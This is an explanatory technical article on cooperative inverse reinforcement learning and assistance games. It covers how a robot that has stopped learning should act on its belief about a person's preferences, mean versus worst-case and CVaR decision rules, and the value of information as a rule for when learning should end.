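# Deploying robots that learn human preferences: how to act when learning ends, outdated estimates, and when to deploy

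## Assistance games and the split between learning and deployment

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine, which researchers call a robot even if it has no body, must infer the goal from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the basic form of the game, which researchers often call CIRL after the paper's title. One version has a learning phase, in which the robot receives evidence about the person's preferences, and a deployment phase, in which it acts alone on the estimate it has by then.

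### Planning and its inverse

The game extends an older model, the Markov decision process, which describes how to act step by step in an uncertain world. This process has a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how good it is, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than immediate ones.

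A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the total discounted reward that it earns on average:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The optimal policy is the one with the highest value. The Q-value of an action is the value of taking that action now and acting optimally from then on.

Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of planning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for the case where the behaviour is optimal. The approach is useful because people are bad at writing reward functions down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its optimal policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Even in an ordinary task like driving, people constantly trade speed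 against safety and comfort but would struggle to state the exact weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proposes recovering such weights from an expert's demonstrations.

Behaviour rarely singles out one reward function, however. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which an expert keeps choosing an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of the three would explain the choice. They therefore keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking a winner. This distribution is the robot's belief. It starts as a prior, which represents what the robot assumes before it has seen anything, and each observation changes it by Bayes' rule:

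P(reward | action) ∝ P(action | reward) × P(reward)

The result is the posterior. Reward functions that made the observed action likely gain probability, and the others lose it. Computing the first factor on the right requires a model of how people act when they have a given reward function, and the posterior depends heavily on that model.

### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in running inverse reinforcement learning on a person and letting the robot optimise the result. First, a robot that watches someone's morning routine may learn that getting coffee for itself is rewarding. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, so that it values the person drinking coffee. The second flaw is more fundamental. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, as if unobserved. But someone who wants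 a robot to learn about coffee would rather explain the steps or show it where the spare beans are, and neither is an efficient way to make a cup.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats the human and the robot as players in a game who receive identical rewards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a kitchen where the human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomato) and cannot tell the robot which.

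| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states of the world, which both players see | how much of each ingredient is ready |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions of the human and of the robot | prepare one unit of an ingredient, or nothing |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | the new amounts follow from what each player prepared |
| Θ | the possible reward parameters θ, of which the human alone sees the true one | sandwich or soup |
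| R | the reward that both players receive, which depends on the state, the actions and θ | 1 for the meal the human wants, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | the probability of each starting state and θ, which both players know | an empty counter, and a chance for each recipe |
| γ | the discount factor | a meal now counts for more than the same meal later |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from P₀, and the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and observe what the other did. Although the definition doesn't require it, the human teaches and the robot learns when this increases their shared reward, because a better-informed robot obtains more of it.

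Two features of this definition matter a great deal for a robot that later has to act alone. One is that θ is static. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the word in the definition itself, and Malik and colleagues write it into the transition rule, which gives zero probability to any step on which θ changes. Whether that is reasonable depends on what θ stands for. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell defended a fixed θ as a description of what a person would want overall, though he conceded that the link from such a θ to daily behaviour might be very complicated. If θ instead stands for how someone feels from day to day, he said, the assumption is "just wrong". (Other researchers have since studied games in which θ changes.)

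A static θ also affects how the robot weighs evidence. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy does not change over time, so the likelihood of a series of observations is a product with one factor for each observation. The order of the factors does not matter, so a choice the human made a year ago changes the robot's belief exactly as much as the same choice made this morning.

The other feature is that the robot's belief about θ is a sufficient statistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every CIRL game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and this belief, so the robot can ignore the history that led to them. Because θ is the only thing the human knows and the robot doesn't, the proof can rewrite the two-player game as a planning problem for a single imaginary coordinator. The coordinator cannot see θ, and gives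 the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if you want soup, do this; if you want a sandwich, do that". Planning problems with a partly hidden state are called partially observable Markov decision processes, and an older result shows that they can be solved optimally using only the belief.

The rewritten problem is still large. In the kitchen, each player has four possible actions, which gives 4² = 16 rules for the human and 64 combinations with the robot's action at every step. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of possible θ. Malik and colleagues cut the 64 combinations to the robot's four actions by computing the human's best reply during planning. Even so, most work used about ten values of θ or fewer until 2025, when *AssistanceZero* described an environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values.

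### Learning first, then acting alone

In the kitchen, the robot keeps learning until the meal is ready because the human is at the counter the whole time. Many robots instead learn from a person demonstrating a task and later do a similar one unsupervised. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as an apprenticeship game, a turn-based CIRL game with two phases. The human and robot alternate actions in the learning phase, and then the robot acts independently in the deployment phase. The human's actions were the robot's only evidence about θ, so its belief about θ doesn't change during deployment.

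The clean split between learning and deployment is an idealisation. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that only academics collect their data, stop, and then run the system on a separate test. In practice, he said, developers keep adjusting a system as their goals and the world change. The apprenticeship game models the case where nobody adjusts the system after learning ends.

Their running example is about office supplies. Human and robot can make paperclips and staples, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth

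θp + (1 − θ)q

The human moves first and can make two items, so the options are (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0), with paperclips first in each pair. The robot sees the human's choice and then makes (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0), and the game ends. Before the human moves, the robot considers all values of θ equally likely.

The robot can make 100 items in a mixed batch or 90 of a single kind, far more than the human's two. A batch of 90 paperclips is worth 90θ and a batch of 90 staples is worth 90(1 − θ), while the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is. The human's two items add little value themselves, but they matter because the robot can learn about θ from them.

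### The noisily rational human

To draw a conclusion from those two items, the robot needs the missing factor in Bayes' rule, the probability that a human with a given θ makes a given choice. The simplest assumption is that the human always picks the best option. A single slip would then rule out the true θ for good, so most methods assume a human who is noisily rational, also called Boltzmann-rational. Such a human usually picks good options and sometimes picks worse ones, and the worse an option is, the less often it comes up. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing an option c from a set of options as

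P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′; θ))

where r(c; θ) is the reward of the option and the sum runs over all the options c′ in the set. When the human acts over many steps, the Q-value takes the place of the reward. The number β says how rational the robot takes the human to be. At β = 0 the human chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfect optimality.

In the office example, β determines how strongly the robot treats the human's choice as evidence about θ. Suppose that θ can only be ¼ or ¾, with equal probability, and that the human considers only the value of their own two items. If θ is ¼, then (0,2) is worth 1.5, (1,1) is worth 1 and (2,0) is worth 0.5. With β = 1, the human picks these with probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and a robot that sees (0,2) raises the probability it assigns to θ = ¼ from 0.5 to 0.73. The same observation raises it to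 0.993 with β = 5 and leaves it at 0.5 with β = 0.

The formula is now used well beyond demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues show that it also fits a person who says which of two robot motions is better, pushes the robot's arm aside, or switches the robot off, as long as the options the person was choosing among can be specified. They also give a reason for its form. Of all the distributions that describe a person whose choices come within some margin of the best on average, it has the maximum entropy, which means it assumes the least. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), it is still the standard choice for learning from human feedback, usually with a fixed β.

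The formula is popular but not necessarily accurate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is particularly harmful, because the robot then mistakes the person's errors for preferences. The formula also does not account for a person who is still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) handles that case with a separate assumption that the person's own estimate of the reward converges to the truth over time.

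### When the human teaches

The noisily rational human is usually still an expert working alone, who performs the task and ignores the robot's need to learn. In an apprenticeship game, the human has good reason to behave differently. For example, a human in the office with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, and a robot that expects an expert would respond by making 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the demonstration is worth only 1, but the robot responds with the mixed batch, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the demonstration and gains 4.1 from the robot's response.

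For any θ, the human working with this robot is choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each item, and 92 paperclips. Getting 51 of each is best when 51 exceeds both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert would make one of each only at exactly θ = 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that expert demonstration is not always the human's best reply to a robot that expects it.

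They also tested the idea in simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time steps, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. They measured regret, the value of the best policy under the true reward minus the value of the robot's policy. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports average regret over 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. When the reward depended on three features of the grid, average regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after demonstrations chosen to teach. With ten features, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3. The experiment measures how much good teaching helps the robot, but not how well real people teach, because the human was simulated.

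A robot that always expects an expert can be impossible to correct in the short run. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a human and a robot who build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the next block must go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second. A perfect expert places the block at the side with probability 1 if the goal is the first shape and ½ if it is the second. If the robot's initial belief in the first shape is b, seeing the human place a block at the side raises it to only 2b/(1 + b) by Bayes' rule. For any b below one third, the result is still below one half, so the robot goes on to build the second shape whatever the human does. Assuming a more rational human does not help, since the calculation already assumes a perfect one. They propose a robot that expects to be taught, and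 so asks why the human chose the side when the top was also available.

### What the split leaves open

The learning phase usually ends before the robot is certain of θ, however well the human teaches. In the office example, it ends after a single choice, which can narrow θ to a range but not to a single value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot should then maximise reward for the average θ under the belief it has when learning ends.

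The definition also doesn't specify when learning should end. In the paper's examples, the learning phase has a length fixed in advance, at one action in the office and half the time steps on the grid. Someone who deploys a real robot has to choose that length. Each further demonstration takes up a person's time, and the robot's updated belief may not lead to a better action.

The game also assumes that θ is fixed. Suppose the human in the office comes to prefer staples after a year of paperclips. The game assigns this change zero probability, and the robot would receive no evidence of it during deployment anyway. What should the robot, or the people responsible for it, do if θ changes?

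## How the robot should act once learning has ended

When the learning phase ends, the robot has a belief about θ and must choose a single policy, even though the best policy may depend on θ. According to the theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it should act as if θ were the mean of that belief. A robot that can't tell whether the human wants mostly paperclips or mostly staples should therefore act like a robot that is certain of a value in between.

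### Why the mean is enough

The theorem extends a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir, and its proof is short. Take any policy π, and let P(sₜ = s | π) be the probability that a robot following π is in state s at time t. If the true parameter is θ, and the reward depends only on the state, the value of the policy is

V(π, θ) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ P(sₜ = s | π) · R(s; θ)

The robot doesn't know θ, so it averages this value over its belief. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and neither the discount nor the probabilities change with θ. Only the reward needs averaging:

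E[V(π, θ)] = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ P(sₜ = s | π) · E[R(s; θ)]

The right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward in each state is the average reward under the belief. An optimal policy for that process has the highest expected value the robot can achieve. It also has the lowest expected regret, because the robot's choice does not change the value of the best policy for θ. So the robot can solve one planning problem with any standard method instead of one for each possible θ.

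Swapping the average and the sum requires P(sₜ = s | π) to be the same for every θ. This condition fails if the transition probabilities depend on θ, for example because the human keeps throwing away items they dislike. It also fails if the robot receives new evidence during deployment. A robot that saw the human frown at the paperclips on Monday could make fewer on Tuesday, so the states it reached would depend on θ. The proof in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation relies on the robot's distribution over θ staying fixed while it acts alone.

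Another assumption is that the reward is linear in θ. The proof gives the mean reward, E[R(s; θ)], which Ramachandran and Amir use in their theorem, but the 2016 theorem uses the reward at the mean θ. The two are the same when the reward is linear, as in the office, where a batch is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. Otherwise they can lead to different actions, and the robot has to use the mean reward. Suppose that a paperclip were worth θ² and a staple always 0.35, and that θ were either 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the mean θ of 0.5, a paperclip is worth 0.25, so the robot would make 90 staples, worth 31.5. But a paperclip is worth 0.5 on average, so 90 paperclips would be worth 45 on average.

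### The mean rule in the office

In the original office game, if m is the mean of θ under the robot's belief, then 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m) on average, 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and the mixed batch is worth 50. The robot should make staples when m is below 4/9, paperclips when m is above 5/9, and the mixed batch in between.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human who makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. The robot starts with a uniform belief on 0 to 1. When it sees two staples, its belief becomes uniform on 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The three possible batches are now worth:

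- 90 × 5/6 = 75 for 90 staples
- 50 for the mixed batch
- 90 × 1/6 = 15 for 90 paperclips

The robot makes staples. The batch will be worth between 60 and 90, depending on the true θ, with an average of 75.

Acting on the mean θ can lead to a different choice than acting on the most probable θ. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.4 to θ = 0.9, and 0.3 each to θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.3. If it acted on the most probable value, it would make 90 paperclips. But the mean is 0.51, so the paperclips would be worth only 45.9 on average, and the mixed batch is better. Ramachandran and Amir warn that beliefs learned from behaviour typically have several peaks, which makes the highest peak a poor summary.

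### Teaching a robot that uses the mean

The robot's belief affects its action only through the mean, so the human in the office doesn't need to communicate θ exactly and only needs to put that mean in the right one of the three ranges. A human who makes one of each item whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 does this.

A robot that knows the human teaches this way has no reason to change its responses. If the human makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so it makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the mean is exactly 0.5, so the robot makes the mixed batch. Each player's policy is then the best reply to the other's, so the pair is an equilibrium. The benefit is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the human and robot together earn about 69.3, compared with 69 when the human demonstrates like an expert. The two ways of demonstrating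 differ for only about 11% of the possible values.

Teaching can matter much more in larger problems, but there it is impractical to find the best demonstration by trying every possibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an approximation for rewards that are a weighted sum of features, with θ as the weights. A feature is any measurable property of a state, such as its closeness to a landmark. A robot that assumes an expert ends up with a policy whose feature totals match those it observed. The human can therefore work out the totals φ_θ that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true θ, and look for a single path τ with similar totals φ(τ):

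choose τ to maximise φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward the human collects on the way, and the second is a penalty for giving a misleading impression. η sets the balance between them. Ideally the penalty would be the regret the demonstration causes later, but calculating this takes a lot of computation, so the squared distance is used as a proxy.

They used this rule to choose the instructive demonstrations in their grid experiment. Each feature was strongest at one point on the grid and faded with distance, and its weight could be positive or negative. One example had two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that area was, while the instructive demonstration visited both areas.

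The robot can choose better paths while still getting much of θ wrong. With ten features, the distance between the true rewards and those the robot inferred fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, while regret fell by almost three quarters. The robot's estimate of the reward function was still poor overall, but the remaining errors affected its choice of path less. With three features, the distance fell from 9.7 to 1.0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this larger difference as a sign that three features are easier to teach.

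They also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, it predicts the same path for many values of θ, so the human's demonstration cannot distinguish between them.

Instructive demonstrations work only if the human and the robot interpret them the same way. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives an example in which as many people want a robot to enter lava as want it to stay out, but the training area contains no lava. If two training routes are equally good, the human can use the choice of route as a code for their preference, and a robot that reads the code correctly will always do what they want. But the code is arbitrary, and a robot that reads it backwards will always do the opposite. If the human picks a route at random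 and the robot ignores the choice, neither can do better by changing alone, so they may never start using a code.

### What the mean leaves out

Under the mean rule, the robot acts the same way whether its belief is concentrated on θ = 0.4 or spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5. In the office, it makes 90 staples in both cases, worth 54 on average. With the spread-out belief, though, θ could turn out to be 0.5, and the staples would then be worth only 45. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, so a robot that maximized its guaranteed value would make the mixed batch instead.

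| Batch | Average value | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 54 | 45 | 5 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 13 |
| 90 paperclips | 36 | 27 | 36 |

The guarantee lowers average earnings by 4. The last column gives a reason to doubt that the mixed batch is the cautious choice. If θ is 0.3, the robot would earn 13 less with the mixed batch than the 63 it could have earned with staples. If it makes staples, it can earn at most 5 less than it would have with the best choice. A robot that minimises its largest possible regret would therefore make staples, as would a robot that uses the mean.

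The stakes are higher when a robot meets something that was not in its training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She has only grass and dirt paths in mind, but the robot is then deployed somewhere that also has lava, for which her reward function gives no useful guidance.

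Their solution is to treat the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, in the same way that a demonstration is evidence. They call it the proxy. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Let w be a possible set of true weights, and φ̃ the average feature totals that the proxy produces in the training environment. The robot's belief is then

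P(w | proxy) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

where β says how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies that she could have written, so that a w which makes every behaviour look good gains no advantage. Computing Z(w) exactly means solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so they approximate it. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. The other pretends that Alice gave about β demonstrations with the feature totals φ̃, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

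If the training environment has no lava, every proxy produces a lava total of zero. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the evidence, and the robot's belief about that weight stays at the prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, its mean is zero, so a robot that uses the mean will drive across lava whenever this shortens the route, even though its belief includes the possibility that lava is terrible.

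### Planning for the worst case

*Inverse Reward Design* therefore combines the belief with a worst-case rule. The robot draws a set of weight vectors w₁, w₂, … from its belief and looks for the path ξ that does best under the least favourable one:

choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

A stricter version takes the minimum separately at every step of the path:

choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

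The stricter, step-by-step rule worked much better in preliminary tests, probably because the sample is limited. The whole-path rule needs a single wᵢ that contains the worst case for every kind of terrain at once, whereas the step-by-step rule can take the worst case for lava from one sample and the worst case for grass from another.

A problem with worst-case rules, but not the mean rule, is that the choice can depend on where the zero of the reward scale is set for each θ. If an amount that varies with θ is added equally to every option's reward, the option with the best worst case can change, but the option with the highest mean stays the same. Suppose the office robot measures each batch by how much more it is worth than 90 staples. Staples now score 0 for every θ, while the mixed batch scores 90θ − 40, which is −13 at θ = 0.3 and 5 at θ = 0.5. The worst-case rule that favoured the mixed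 batch now favours staples, because 0 is better than −13.

The robot therefore needs a sensible point of comparison. One option is to set the reward of the starting state to zero, which makes the robot stay where it is when its estimates vary a lot. Another is to compare each path with the average behaviour in training, so that an uncertain robot tries to do something familiar. Comparison with training behaviour worked best in the preliminary tests, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps that a familiar kind of path was usually available. According to *Inverse Reward Design*, the right choice probably depends on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still presents several options, including worst cases per state or per path and comparison with baseline features.

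The main experiment used grid maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass in training, with 5% lava added in the test. A robot that took the proxy literally often drove into the lava. When each terrain had its own feature, the robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided lava. It also did well in a harder version where it had no feature for lava and saw only 50 raw sensor values per square. It did worse when it first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target before it reasoned about rewards. Alice was simulated, so the experiment gives little evidence about the mistakes that real designers make.

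The drawback of this method is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad. *Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid for the same reason it avoids lava.

### Between the mean and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user choose how cautious the robot should be. They use two measures from finance. Value-at-risk at level α, written VaR, is the return that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability α under the robot's belief. At α = 0.95, it marks the edge of the worst 5% of cases. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average return within those worst cases:

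CVaR = E[ return | return ≤ VaR ]

CVaR is more useful for planning. VaR takes no account of how bad the worst 5% are, and finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. CVaR counts rare disasters in proportion to their size. For a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, the best policy is the solution of a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers can solve efficiently. The full method, called BROIL, maximises a weighted combination:

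λ × E[return] + (1 − λ) × CVaR

This reduces to the mean rule when λ = 1 and to the CVaR alone when λ = 0. In the office, if the belief is spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5, the value of 90 staples is spread evenly from 45 to 63. The worst 5% of cases lie between 45 and 45.9, so the CVaR, which is their average, is 45.45. The combined value for staples is 54λ + 45.45(1 − λ), which exceeds the mixed batch's 50 when λ is above about 0.53. Below that, the robot makes the mixed batch.

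Brown and colleagues first tested the method on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state, the robot can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but occasionally causes very expensive damage, a risk that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 possible reward functions and set α to 0.99. With λ = 1, the robot never replaced parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst cases for a small loss in average return, because the damage is rare but very expensive.

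The other test used a small grid of white and red squares. The single demonstration stayed on white squares, which left it unclear how bad red ones were. With λ = 1, the robot took a shortcut through red. With λ = 0, its route depended on whether its return was compared with the demonstrator's. When it maximised CVaR of its own return, it still crossed one red square, because white squares might be bad too and a longer route would cross more of them. When it maximised CVaR of its return minus the demonstrator's, it avoided red altogether, because the demonstrator had never gone there and any red square risked a lower return than the demonstrator's.

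BROIL did better than two earlier methods, one fully adversarial and one risk-neutral, on both average return and CVaR. But Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the belief that BROIL had used for planning, not on a chosen true reward function. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL uses a belief well, but not how well it does when the belief is wrong. They also say that the method does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to robots with continuous movements and unknown transition probabilities, where the linear program no longer applies.

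### When caution is worth its cost

A robot doesn't always need a cautious rule to keep away from unfamiliar things. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, trained a simulated ground vehicle on demonstrations that kept almost entirely to asphalt and never came near mud. Their rule gives each terrain its mean weight, or the lowest weight allowed if uncertainty about that weight reaches a threshold. They compared it with a standard method that picks a single best-fitting reward function. That method gave mud a weight of zero, which was higher than its weight for grass.

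In two of the three test areas, the vehicle using their rule stayed out of the mud entirely, while the standard method spent 17% and 90% of its time there. In the first of these areas, avoiding the mud meant a path length of 436 instead of 267. In the second, the vehicle's path was slightly shorter than the standard method's, at 455 against 465. (These figures are for a uniform prior.)

However, the uncertainty about mud was 0.981 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the threshold of 0.99, so the vehicle never used the lowest weight. It avoided the mud only because the mean weight was negative (−0.69). The possible weights were −2, −1, 0 and 1, so an unknown terrain had a negative average before the vehicle had seen any demonstrations. A robot that acts on the mean can be cautious about the unknown if its prior is pessimistic, but how reliable that caution is depends on the prior.

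The argument for using the mean is strongest when the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet and the reward function penalizes disasters in proportion to how bad they are. If a crash counts as a thousand times worse than a delay, the mean already reflects that severity, and a separate rule for bad cases would count it twice. Brown and colleagues' example of a low-risk case is a vacuum robot that encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern, where a mistake would do little harm and constant hesitation would make the robot useless.

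Using the mean is still risky for a robot that acts many times. Good and bad luck don't even out, because θ is the same every time. If the human in the office has θ = 0.5, the robot with the spread-out belief loses 5 on every batch for as long as it is deployed. Luck evens out only across people. A company with thousands of such customers, with θ spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5, would earn them an average of 4 more per batch by using the mean. But about 28% of them, those with θ above 4/9, would have been better off with the mixed batch, and their robots would never learn this.

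The case for caution is strongest when a mistake is irreversible and the robot's belief about it comes mostly from the prior, as with lava. In Brown and colleagues' example, a self-driving car that detects an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes, even if most such objects turn out to be harmless. They also point out that a car that plans only for the worst cases might never merge onto a busy motorway, so even for driving they recommend giving the average case some weight.

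All of these rules only trade some consequences of not knowing θ for others. *Inverse Reward Design* suggests that the robot's uncertainty is better used to decide what to ask the designer next. The answers would let the robot tell the lava from the pot of gold, but a robot in the deployment phase has nobody to ask.

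## What is lost when the robot stops learning

Suppose the office robot believes that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, and that it will make one batch a month for a year. If it has stopped learning, it makes the mixed batch every month, for a total of 600. If the human instead reveals θ after the first batch, the robot can make the best batch for that θ in the other eleven months. Those batches are worth 53.3 each on average (calculated below), which brings the expected total to about 637, so the robot that has stopped learning gets about 6% less.

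### A larger set of policies

A robot that keeps learning can base each action on the whole history hₜ of states and actions so far. Its policy has the form π(aₜ | hₜ). A robot that stops learning after step k can use only the evidence it had by then, together with the current state:

π(aₜ | hₖ, sₜ) for t > k

A robot that keeps learning could also follow any of these restricted policies by ignoring the later evidence, so its best policy is worth at least as much. It is worth more only if some later evidence would change an action.

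This argument treats the human's policy as fixed. In a simplified version of the kitchen game by Malik and colleagues, the human picks ingredients based only on the recipe they want and what is already on the counter. The robot can then treat the human as part of its environment, with the recipe as a hidden part of the state and each ingredient the human picks as an observation that helps to reveal it. According to *AssistanceZero*, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) showed that finding the robot's best response to any fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits the same work with showing that such a robot can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning can.

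The advantage is only guaranteed if the robot can compute its best policy and has an accurate model of the human. Neither is easy.

### Acting before the goal is clear

In the kitchen, a robot that keeps learning can start cooking before it knows whether the human wants a sandwich or soup. In an example plan from Malik and colleagues, the robot first prepares meat, which both recipes need. If the human then prepares bread, the robot adds a second slice for a sandwich. If the human prepares tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes for soup, and if the human also prepares meat, it does nothing. A robot that had stopped learning would have to choose between sandwich and soup at the start.

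Future evidence can also make waiting worthwhile. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an assistance game in which the robot has a provisional objective and learns the true one at a later time step. It shows that the best policy trades off reward under the provisional objective against the robot's ability to achieve a range of future tasks. Suppose the office robot has enough wire for only one batch, and the human will reveal θ next month. Using the wire now is worth 50, and waiting is worth 53.3γ, where γ is the discount factor for one month. The robot should wait if γ is above about 0.94, but it would gain nothing by waiting if no more evidence were coming.

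A robot can also do something badly to learn from the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine one that asks what the button with the steam symbol does, then tries to make coffee with the human's guidance, even if the first cups are undrinkable. The human's reactions to those cups can improve all the later ones, but in a deployment phase the robot no longer learns, so an undrinkable cup has no such benefit.

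### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected value of acting after learning θ, minus the value of the best action now. If V(a, θ) is the value of action a when the true parameter is θ, then

value of information = E[ maxₐ V(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ V(a, θ) ]

In the first term the robot learns θ and then chooses, so it can pick a different action for each θ. In the second it has to pick one action for all of them. With θ spread evenly from 1/3 to 2/3, the best batches are:

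| True θ | Probability | Best batch | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 to 4/9 | 1/3 | 90 staples | 55 |
| 4/9 to 5/9 | 1/3 | 50 of each | 50 |
| 5/9 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 90 paperclips | 55 |

The average over the three rows is 53.3. Without further information, the robot's best choice is the mixed batch, worth 50. Perfect knowledge of θ is therefore worth 10/3 units. No question about a single batch can be worth more, because an answer can at most reveal θ. The robot's expected regret if it acts now is also 10/3 units.

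Most questions are worth less than this limit. Suppose the robot asks whether the human prefers paperclips to staples. If the answer is staples, the robot's belief about the value of a paperclip becomes uniform between 1/3 and 1/2, with a mean of 5/12, and 90 staples have an expected value of 52.5. If the answer is paperclips, 90 paperclips have the same expected value. The question is therefore worth 2.5, because the robot could expect 50 without asking.

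The robot gains nothing from asking a question if it would make the same batch whatever the answer. For example, if θ could only be 0.1 or 0.2, the robot would make 90 staples in either case.

These values are for one batch. If the robot will make twelve batches, the question about paperclips and staples is worth 30, because the answer improves every batch. A robot that will be deployed for years should therefore ask many questions that wouldn't be worth asking before a single task.

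### When to stop asking

Suppose that a question q costs c(q), measured in the same units as the reward. The cost might be the value of the human's time. If the robot asks, it can expect to earn

E[ maxₐ E[ V(a, θ) | answer ] ] − c(q)

where the outer average is over the possible answers. If it acts now, it can expect maxₐ E[V(a, θ)]. Asking is better when the difference between these two expected values, leaving out the cost, is larger than c(q). This gives an economic stopping rule: the robot should end the learning phase when every available question costs more than it is expected to gain.

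For example, if asking a question loses 3 units of value, a robot making one batch shouldn't ask whether the human prefers paperclips, but a robot making two batches should, because the question is then worth 5 units.

The rule is much older than assistance games. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first published in 1991) applies it to medical diagnosis. In the paper, an expert system should recommend a test only if its net value of information, which is the test's value minus its cost, is positive.

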